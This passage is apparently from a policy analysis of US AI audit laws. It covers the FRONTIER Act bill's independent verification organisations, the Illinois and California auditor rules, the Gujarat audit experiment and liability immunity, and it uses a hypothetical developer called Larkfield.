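Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act bill takes much of its wording from the Illinois law. The U.S. House text has almost the same rules on conflicts of interest, the contents of the report and the 30-day period for publication. As in Illinois, the auditor must assess how far senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. Section 5 adds an adequacy assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to do this work.

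| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months |
| Question | Did the developer obey section 10, including its own framework? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Do the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce the risk enough? |
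| Start | 1 January 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after a licensed IVO has capacity |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | A report at least every six months |
| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The bill's three checks apply only to developers that meet both its revenue and its spending thresholds, so a company that spent billions on research and sold nothing would be exempt. Requiring both is a poor test, because a model can be dangerous before anyone has paid for it.

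Federal auditors would have better access than those in Illinois but a narrower task, since they would check only the framework and not whether the company had misled the public. Federal fines would also be much heavier. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's cosponsors, confirms that the $1 million limit on fines applies to each day of a violation. A company that went thirty days without the audit could owe $30 million, so skipping it would no longer save money.

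The FRONTIER Act bill is inconsistent about whether the government receives the full audit report. Its audit provisions give the government a redacted copy, but its general rule on redactions requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. Congress would do well to keep the general rule.

### One IVO cycle at Larkfield

If Larkfield grows again and counts as very large, its IVO must assess the risks of internal use as well as public release. The IVO can ask for unredacted records, interviews and access to systems. Larkfield may set security rules but must tailor them narrowly to protect its secrets, and the IVO must report any material limit on what it saw.

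The IVO decides how often to report, based on how serious the risks are and how fast they change, but it may not wait longer than six months. If it delivers a report on 1 March, the latest dates for the steps that follow are these:

| Latest date | Step | Rule in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO sends its report to the government and Larkfield simultaneously | At least every six months |
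| 15 March | Larkfield tells the IVO how it has responded or will respond | 14 days after receiving the report |
| 22 March | The IVO gives Larkfield a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate | 7 days after receiving the response |
| 31 March | Larkfield files its own report with the government and publishes a redacted copy of the IVO's report | 30 days after receiving the report |
| 1 September | The IVO delivers its next report | Six months after the previous one |

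The government's copy goes to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. The government and Larkfield receive their copies at the same time, so Larkfield can't withhold a bad report while it prepares an explanation.

In this case the March report finds that the biology test was too weak to support the score of 57%. The IVO recommends a full retest and, until it is finished, a stricter filter on biology questions. Larkfield replies that it will repeat the test in the summer and leave the filter alone. The IVO considers this inadequate. Larkfield must include that opinion in its 31 March filing, along with a copy of its framework and a summary of the IVO's main concerns.

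An IVO doesn't have to wait for the next report if circumstances change. If it concludes on 4 May, from new evidence, that users can easily get past even the stricter filter it recommended, its earlier advice would no longer make the model safe enough. It must then send a supplemental report to the government and the company within seven days. The report must also cover whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the report arrives on 11 May, Larkfield has until 18 May to respond, the IVO has another seven days to judge the response, and Larkfield must file both with the government by 1 June.

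These deadlines are demanding but workable. Fourteen days is too short to repeat a fifteen-day test, but by then Larkfield only has to describe what it plans to do. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check that Larkfield ran the summer test.

The public would see much less than the government would. Larkfield must publish the March report, with redactions to protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. It doesn't have to publish the IVO's opinion on its response or the supplemental report in May. Customers would learn that the IVO had found a problem, but might not learn that Larkfield's response was inadequate or that the problem had worsened. The bill also exempts the government's copies of the assessment reports and supporting material from freedom-of-information requests.

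The rules on redaction are better. If the attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports, thinks Larkfield has redacted too much, they can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions. The Under Secretary may read the full report and has 30 days to decide. In METR's work at Anthropic, by contrast, the company alone decided what readers could see.

### When the company ignores the verifier

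A very large developer can be fined for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access, missing a filing or misleading the government about its response. But no clause prohibits the developer from having inadequate safeguards or rejecting the IVO's advice. Larkfield could keep selling the model with its filter unchanged if it reported this truthfully and filed every document on time.

The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap, because the bill requires rules on the circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license". The phrase could refer to developers, but it appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and may apply only to them. As the bill stands, the most thorough check in American AI law would produce only a nonbinding opinion, so Congress should state that a developer must either carry out a recommendation or persuade the Under Secretary that it is unnecessary.

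The exception is that if the IVO finds that Larkfield 5 poses an imminent catastrophic risk because its safeguards are inadequate, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. Under section 8, the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, sale or internal use. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and against frontier developers too small to need an IVO.

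The process starts with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary judgement. Larkfield would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. If the Secretary served the order on 8 May, Larkfield would have until 18 May to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The order could last at most 45 days, until 22 June. If Larkfield asked on the last day and the Secretary took the full 30 days, only five days would remain to replace the provisional order with a final one.

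A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. It would normally cover modified versions of Larkfield 5 and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so Larkfield couldn't avoid it by releasing a smaller version of the model. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

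Larkfield could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but no court could block a provisional order before the final order, except on constitutional grounds. This is a lot of power to give one official, though the short time limits make it easier to defend. The bill also makes section 8 the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised bans but leave no federal alternative if a Secretary refused to act.

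The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe. Under a literal reading, a small chance of disaster that exists today is already "present", even if the disaster is years away. A court might well reject that reading because it would make "imminent" almost meaningless. But an IVO with 72 hours to decide would have no such ruling to rely on, and would need a clearer definition.

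### Whether benefits outweigh catastrophe

Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act bill defines how much risk is acceptable. Mitigation is adequate if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. There is a good argument for this test. A rule that allowed no risk would ban every frontier model, including those that might help to cure diseases, and any other rule has to trade benefits against risks.

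To apply it, the IVO would have to put both on the same scale. Suppose that the worst plausible misuse of Larkfield 5 is a pandemic that kills a million people, and that the IVO values each life at $10 million. The loss would be $10 trillion. If the model's benefits over its lifetime came to $5 billion, the probability at which benefits and expected loss were equal would be:

$5 billion / $10 trillion = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

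The IVO would therefore have to establish whether the chance of a pandemic was above or below 1 in 2,000. A score of 57% on laboratory problems isn't enough to determine that. From the same score, two competent biologists could estimate the chance at 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000, and both could defend their estimates. The other figures are at least as uncertain. The forecast of benefits would probably come from Larkfield's product team, so the people with the strongest interest in a launch would again be involved in the assessment.

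The test would also produce strange results even if every number were certain. If Larkfield 5 became popular and its benefits rose to $50 billion, the acceptable chance of a pandemic would rise to 1 in 200, even though the people who died might never have used the model or benefited from it.

The test also would not require a cheap safeguard if the model could pass without one. If the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 4,000, the expected loss is $2.5 billion, which is less than the $5 billion in benefits. A better filter costing $1 million might halve the chance and cut the expected loss by $1.25 billion, but Larkfield could pass without buying it. A better test would also require every safeguard whose reduction in risk was clearly worth its cost.

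A private verifier can apply the bill's test to easy cases. On biological risk, a model that knows almost no biology passes, and a model without safeguards that reliably guides amateurs through making a pathogen fails. For models between these extremes, the verifier would be making a non-technical judgment about how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product.

The bill offers a partial solution by requiring the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments and approve each IVO's methods before licensing it. Those rules could assign a value to a life, specify which harms to count and set a maximum probability for each. Without such rules, two licensed IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

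### Supporters, critics and the override of state law

The bill's lead sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, told Ripon Advance that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules. The bill has five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan. The safety group Fathom (2026) welcomed it as the most complete federal framework so far for independent verification.

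MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the framework shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard. The article calls this route "reverse federalism". The position makes commercial sense, since following one set of rules costs less than following several. But the three laws share disclosure and incident reporting requirements, not adequacy assessments, so the endorsement doesn't show that OpenAI wants an IVO to judge its safeguards.

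Section 9, the most contested part of the bill, would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. These three areas are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, because section 9 doesn't list them.

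Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, explains that the FRONTIER Act comes from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The dispute began with a draft of that proposal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the draft in June and reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection.

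The July bill addresses part of this criticism by expressly allowing states to protect children from AI systems and to apply civil rights and consumer law to the companies and people who use them. But the objection is now stronger on frontier safety, because section 9 has no end date, whereas the June draft would have limited the states for three years. Haworth's image of a ceiling fits section 9 because Illinois could not respond to a failed audit system by requiring a better one.

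Section 9 also has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year before they needed a federal framework or audit, and the IVO assessments would come later still. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its existing framework duty, with no federal duty yet in place. The word "new" could preserve existing state laws if courts took it to mean obligations adopted after the bill, but it could preserve very little if they took it to mean obligations beyond the federal ones.

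The Illinois Act has a better solution, which lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has recognised as substantially equivalent, provided the standard includes independent audits at least as demanding in substance. Breaking the federal standard would then count as breaking the Illinois Act. Companies would avoid duplicate work, and the state audit would remain available until a federal one existed. Congress could use the same approach by delaying the override until the first federal audits were complete.

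Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. He is right about the records. The bill requires companies and IVOs to keep assessment reports and the supporting material, but it doesn't explicitly require developers to log tests as they run them. If Larkfield had kept no record of when the model had its tools, an auditor arriving months later might never discover the missing eleven days. The Under Secretary could fix this by including test logs in the minimum requirements for frameworks. Illinois law has the same gap and gives no agency an equivalent power to fill it.

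Germer's point about independence is harder to judge from the text. The bill bans compliance auditors from having financial interests or charging fees that depend on results, and it requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry. But Larkfield would still choose and hire its own verifier.

### The bill in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act is still in committee, according to LegiScan. Congress has moved slowly on AI bills in general. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act lapses on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

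Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Smith (2026) suggests in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though it won't end the patchwork of state laws. Trahan's support makes a new version of the FRONTIER Act plausible, and the override of state law is the part most likely to change. Large developers can't plan on any of this. Illinois has the only compulsory audit with a set date, and a company that wants useful records for its first auditor should start keeping them in 2027.

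## Who chooses, pays and supervises the verifiers

Larkfield will choose its first Illinois auditor itself. Suppose two firms apply. One reruns randomly chosen tests and insists on seeing raw answers, and its last client missed a launch date. The other always finishes on time and rarely asks for anything twice. Neither owns Larkfield shares and both charge a flat fee, so the Illinois Act lets Larkfield hire either. If it picks the second, the first firm learns that being thorough can lose it work.

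### How an outside verifier becomes dependent

Suppose the winning firm has 20 staff and an income of $4 million a year, of which Larkfield pays $1.5 million. Larkfield can't make this year's fee depend on this year's finding, but it can decide next year whether to renew the contract. Without the contract, the firm would lose more than a third of its income and perhaps seven jobs.

Larkfield also controls how fast its staff answer the auditors' questions, so an auditor with a deadline has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the company. Individual auditors may hope for a job at Larkfield, where the pay is far higher. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that some assessors may hold shares in AI companies they used to work for, which they often can't sell for some time. Any of these ties can weaken scrutiny, even without fraud.

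The small number of clients makes all this worse. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Ripon Advance that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". If a verifier has five possible clients and a reputation for strictness puts off two, it loses 40% of its market.

### Four ways to choose and pay

| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | Main weakness |
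|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires | The developer | The developer | Verifiers compete to please the company they check |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Developers, through contributions | Developers may influence the fund or leave it |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator, by lot or from a list | The developer, through a fixed fee or levy | Few verifiers to choose from |
| Direct government examination | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Political pressure, and salaries too low for specialists |

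Letting the developer hire the verifier has advantages. Larkfield can look for a verifier whose skills fit its model and whose security it trusts, and the work can start quickly. Competition among verifiers would improve quality if the people who rely on the reports chose the verifier, but it is less likely to do so when the choice belongs to Larkfield, which wants a clean report.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time of the proposal, such spending at the top companies ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications and rotate assessors who had worked with one company for a set period.

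This would stop Larkfield from rewarding a lenient assessor directly. However, Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, to start the fund. If contributions stayed voluntary, several companies could threaten to leave together after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would solve that problem, and the FRONTIER Act bill already contains a small one, under which the government would charge large developers for the cost of registering them.

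### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. The scheme already had safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who cheated. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at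 a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
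- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

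To learn how honest the ordinary audits were, the researchers also backchecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particulates (fine airborne matter), but in the backchecks 59% were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range where a plant passes and its figure still looks believable. Only 19% of the backchecks fell in that range.

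Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came largely from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors.

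A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that emissions at plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. An honest report put those plants at the greatest risk because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The new rules did not end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed, although non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They argue that the rules depend on each other, because a higher fee without backchecks could simply enrich a dishonest auditor, and backchecks without random assignment would leave auditors wanting a reputation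 for leniency.

### How far the result applies to AI

Under the old Gujarat scheme, as in the Illinois audit, the company being audited chose and paid the auditor. Gujarat also limited how many consecutive years an auditor could work for the same company, which Illinois does not, yet false reporting was still common. This suggests that rotating AI verifiers may not be enough to prevent false reports.

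Backchecks would work well for factual claims about testing. A second team could rerun Larkfield's biology test, or compare the run logs with the auditor's account of them. Backchecks would have to cover a larger share of reports than in Gujarat, because each verifier would write fewer. A Gujarat auditor who falsified ten reports, each with an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one check. A verifier with one client who falsified both of its reports in a year would have a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²). With so few reports, a regulator could backcheck part of every one.

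The method works much less well for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Gujarat limited particulates to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second reading could show that the first was wrong. If two verifiers disagree about whether Larkfield 5's benefits outweigh the chance of a pandemic, the second opinion doesn't prove the first wrong, and paying verifiers for accuracy would reward them for guessing what their colleagues will say.

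Random assignment would also be harder, because a regulator of frontier AI might have only three or four firms to choose from, while Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Larkfield could fairly object to a firm that worked for a rival or had weak security. The regulator could allow objections on those two grounds only and rule on them itself, which would still stop Larkfield from picking a lenient firm.

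The trial also does not show that honest reports would change AI companies' behaviour. The regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten in the year before the trial began. But under the FRONTIER Act bill, a developer could carry on as before after an honest report, as long as it met its filing duties and the danger was not imminent.

The trial is a strong reason to take the choice of verifier away from the company, especially for compliance audits, where someone can check the auditor's findings. It doesn't show that AI evaluators fake their results, and METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that they don't.

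### Licences under the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act bill lets developers choose their verifiers and relies on government licensing to keep those verifiers honest. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, an organisation that wants to become an IVO would have to submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would cover the organisation's tests and metrics, how it will recommend corrections and follow them up, how its methods will keep pace with technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on licences.

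The Under Secretary may grant a licence only if the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry and if every element of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No applicant could meet the second condition if "ensure" were read literally, because an IVO can't guarantee those levels when the developer may ignore its advice. The Under Secretary would presumably read the word less strictly.

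The licence has to go if the Under Secretary finds any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it has verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
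- It has broken its duties under the verification section of the bill.

An IVO has a defence to the finding about failed models if it identified the problem, recommended adequate corrections, and can show that the developer's failure to make them was the cause. This is fair, since otherwise Larkfield's verifier could lose its licence because Larkfield refused to make corrections. The defence also gives an IVO a reason to report every doubt and recommend an expensive remedy for each.

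That caution may not balance the pressure to please the client, because the pressure returns with every contract renewal, while the licence is at risk only after somebody notices a failure. With improbable harms, that may never happen.

The bill is also weaker on conflicts of interest for IVOs than for compliance auditors, even though IVOs have the more important job. Its express bans on financial interests and result-based fees cover only the compliance auditor. The Under Secretary would write the conflict rules for IVOs later, including rules on disclosing funding sources. The bill doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one developer, or stop the IVO's lead assessor from joining that developer the month after an assessment. Larkfield could also replace its IVO after a critical report. Congress should at least require a developer to get the Under Secretary's consent before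 dismissing its IVO.

One clause could support something close to the Gujarat system. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and the wording seems broad enough to allow a different IVO to do it. The bill allows, but doesn't require, the Under Secretary to choose that second IVO at random and to order such checks regularly. If the Under Secretary did both, the first IVO would know that another might repeat its work.

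### Immunity from suit

Under the bill, a licensed IVO would be immune, in federal and state law, from all claims for loss resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct.

The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of emergency medicines and vaccines. Under this definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that made harm highly probable. Victims would have to prove this by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the IVO's documents before the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that had followed the bill's requirements and the Under Secretary's rules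 could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

An IVO that carelessly skipped the biology test would therefore owe the victims nothing. A company that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack could not sue even over deliberate misconduct, because the exception doesn't cover property. The bill forbids IVOs to knowingly misrepresent facts, but its fines apply only to developers, so the main penalty for a dishonest IVO would be losing its licence. Deliberately lying to the government could still be a crime under other federal law.

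There is a good case for giving IVOs some protection from liability. Suppose an IVO has $10 million in assets and a model it approved causes $10 billion in damage. Even if the victims took everything the IVO owned, they would recover only 0.1 per cent of their losses. Liability on that scale could also deter the firms with the most to lose, including large audit firms with reputations to protect. The work might then go to small companies that could close after a disaster.

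The threat of a lawsuit also makes people careful, and an IVO that depends on its client for income needs extra reasons to be careful. Near-total immunity would also remove a form of private supervision by insurers. An insurer that had to pay for a verifier's negligence would ask how the verifier chose its samples and might raise the verifier's premium after a sloppy report.

Capping liability would keep much of this benefit. Congress could make IVOs liable for gross negligence up to, say, ten times the client's annual fee, and require them to carry insurance for that amount. An IVO that earned $5 million a year from Larkfield would be liable for up to $50 million. That would cover very little of the harm from a large disaster, but an insurer could price it. If no insurer would offer the cover, Congress would have better evidence than it has now that verifiers need full immunity.

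### What California enacted

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. They create a voluntary designation and a compulsory register. Both are much more modest than the state licensing process for IVOs described in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified in favour of the laws.

The designation comes from Senate Bill 813. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements and criteria for IVOs, and procedures for suspending them. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers also don't have to hire an IVO, though Larkfield might still choose to hire one to impress its customers.

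SB 813 uses part of the EU Code's definition of an independent evaluator but omits its reference to financial dependence. An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement, so the agency could still limit an IVO's income from one client.

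An early draft of the law, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have rewarded developers for obtaining a certificate. In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. That would have given Larkfield a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier. Under the final text, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This rule is better because a court can give a thorough audit more weight than a shallow one. The law also gives verifiers no immunity.

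Under Assembly Bill 1405, which is compulsory, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the same agency. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors must publish their procedures, state the limits of each audit and keep their evidence for ten years. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the register after giving them a chance to respond.

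AB 1405's rules on independence are more specific than those in the federal bill. An auditor can't review controls that it designed, and it can't assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for the subject of that audit while working for the client in the previous 12 months. But CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the legislature weakened the rule on auditors going to work for clients. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so a member of Larkfield's audit team could apply for one as soon as that work ended. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

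Registration also involves little vetting, since the agency collects information about an auditor but doesn't have to decide whether it is competent. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that the bill was premature because the field lacked objective standards, and that a register without them would "breed distrust", Citizen Portal reported. The criticism has some merit, because customers may mistake a registration number for approval despite the disclaimer that the agency must publish. But with a register, a regulator can at least see who is doing the audits, and whistleblowers have somewhere to complain.

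Cost could be a bigger problem. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The agency may set fees up to the reasonable cost of running the register. If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would owe $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could easily pay but a university laboratory could not. The agency doesn't have to recover the full cost, and it should charge small non-profits much less.

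SB 813 and AB 1405 might survive the FRONTIER Act's override of state rules, because the override concerns obligations on developers and these laws mostly regulate auditors. A federally licensed IVO might then also have to register in California.

### Virginia's study

Virginia has ordered a feasibility study but has not created a licence for IVOs. The bill as introduced, summarised in Legilist's *HB 797* (2026), would have had a state technology agency license IVOs with help from an advisory board. The enacted text, Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), required the commission to consider the available measures of risk, existing standards and the cost to the state, and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to examine licensing only if it first recommended a framework.

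Fathom (2026), which campaigns for IVOs, called Virginia the first state to advance the idea through legislation and cited votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0. Those votes were for a study, which is easier to pass by a large majority than a licensing system, so they are weak evidence of whether Virginia's legislators would make IVO checks mandatory.

### Governments as verifiers

A government can avoid the problem of payment by doing the examination itself. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has obtained from the developer is not enough to judge compliance. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that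 refuses.

The Commission may also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. They work for the Commission and must be independent of any AI provider. If Larkfield's own evaluators had received only three days of access, the AI Office could choose a virologist to evaluate the model. The article lets the Commission investigate particular cases but does not require it to examine every model before launch.

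In 2026, the United States moved towards examining AI models before release, with much less basis in law. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

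It is reasonable to keep the details of a weapons test secret, but not the rules examiners apply. If companies and the public don't know what the examiners look for, they can't tell a safety decision from a political favour. Governments also have their own interests, because they buy AI models, want their national companies to win, and may dislike a company's politics. An official who depends on a minister for promotion may find it as hard to report bad news as a tester who depends on the head of research.

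In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would place evaluators inside frontier laboratories, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford resident evaluators and long assessments more easily than a new competitor can.

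Sacks's criticism isn't decisive, because a company can benefit from a rule that also protects the public. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as the state laws already do through revenue thresholds, and the power to block training would apply to Anthropic as well as its rivals. The risk of capture depends more on who controls the evaluators. METR's team worked inside Anthropic with the company's permission. With a legal right of entry, evaluators would not have to fear losing access after a critical report. Sacks's criticism would be much stronger if Anthropic could still choose, pay or remove the evaluators.

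Government evaluators who work on site at an AI company could also come to share its outlook, as bank risk officers sometimes do. Their agency could move them to another developer every year or two and have a colleague who has never worked on site review their conclusions.

### How many verifiers there are

No organisation in the United States yet holds an IVO licence or designation, because the federal FRONTIER Act has not passed and California has not written its criteria. The groups that have published assessments of frontier developers are mostly small non-profits, such as METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes. The federal bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, the barriers to entry and their independence from the industry. Congress could ask for that report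 without waiting for the bill to pass.

Verification may need fewer people than the shortage suggests. METR's recent study at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and covered one main question. If an IVO report had to answer eight questions of that size every six months, it would take 220 weeks of work, or between eight and nine full-time people. Covering five very large developers would take about 42. The true figure could easily be twice as high, since IVOs also need managers, security staff and people to follow up earlier findings.

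Even a government or a large audit firm with the money to hire that many people would have to compete for them with the developers, who can often offer higher pay as well as shares. Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent work so far, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. A levy would give verifiers a steadier income, and so a reason to train people who may take two years to become useful.

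Standards are also at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a risk management framework in 2023, which the Transparency Coalition calls the only generally recognised one for AI. This claim overlooks international standards, including ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. But the American framework is voluntary and broad, and a certified management system shows mainly that a company has orderly procedures. A verifier could not use either to decide whether 57% on the biology test is too high.

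The American timetable is also in the wrong order. Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. California's IVO criteria are due the same day, and its register does not have to open until a year later. Larkfield could therefore hire its first auditor before any state has checked an AI auditor's qualifications. California's agency could help by publishing draft criteria in 2027, so that Larkfield's directors could at least judge the two applicants against those.

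## Financial audit as a model

If Larkfield sold shares on an American stock exchange, an accounting firm would have to check its accounts every year against detailed public standards, and a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), could check the accounting firm. AI verifiers have no such standards or inspector. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends creating an "auditor of auditors" for them, modelled on the PCAOB. Whether that would work depends on how well the accounting system performs and how closely a company's accounts resemble an assessment of catastrophic risk.

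### What an audit opinion covers

Larkfield's managers prepare the accounts, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances under a set of accounting rules. PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the general standard for auditors of listed companies, requires "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level, that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The opinion covers only the reporting, so a company that makes a large loss can still get a clean opinion if it reports the loss correctly.

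A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably think that it significantly changed the available information. That test is too vague to plan an audit around, so PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010) requires auditors to express it as a specific amount of money. Suppose Larkfield makes a profit of $40 million. A common rule of thumb is 5% of profit, which gives a limit of $2 million. The auditor would then set a lower limit, perhaps $1.5 million, for errors in a single account such as revenue, because several small errors can add up to a large one. The limit would be lower still for sensitive items, such as payments to a director's own company.

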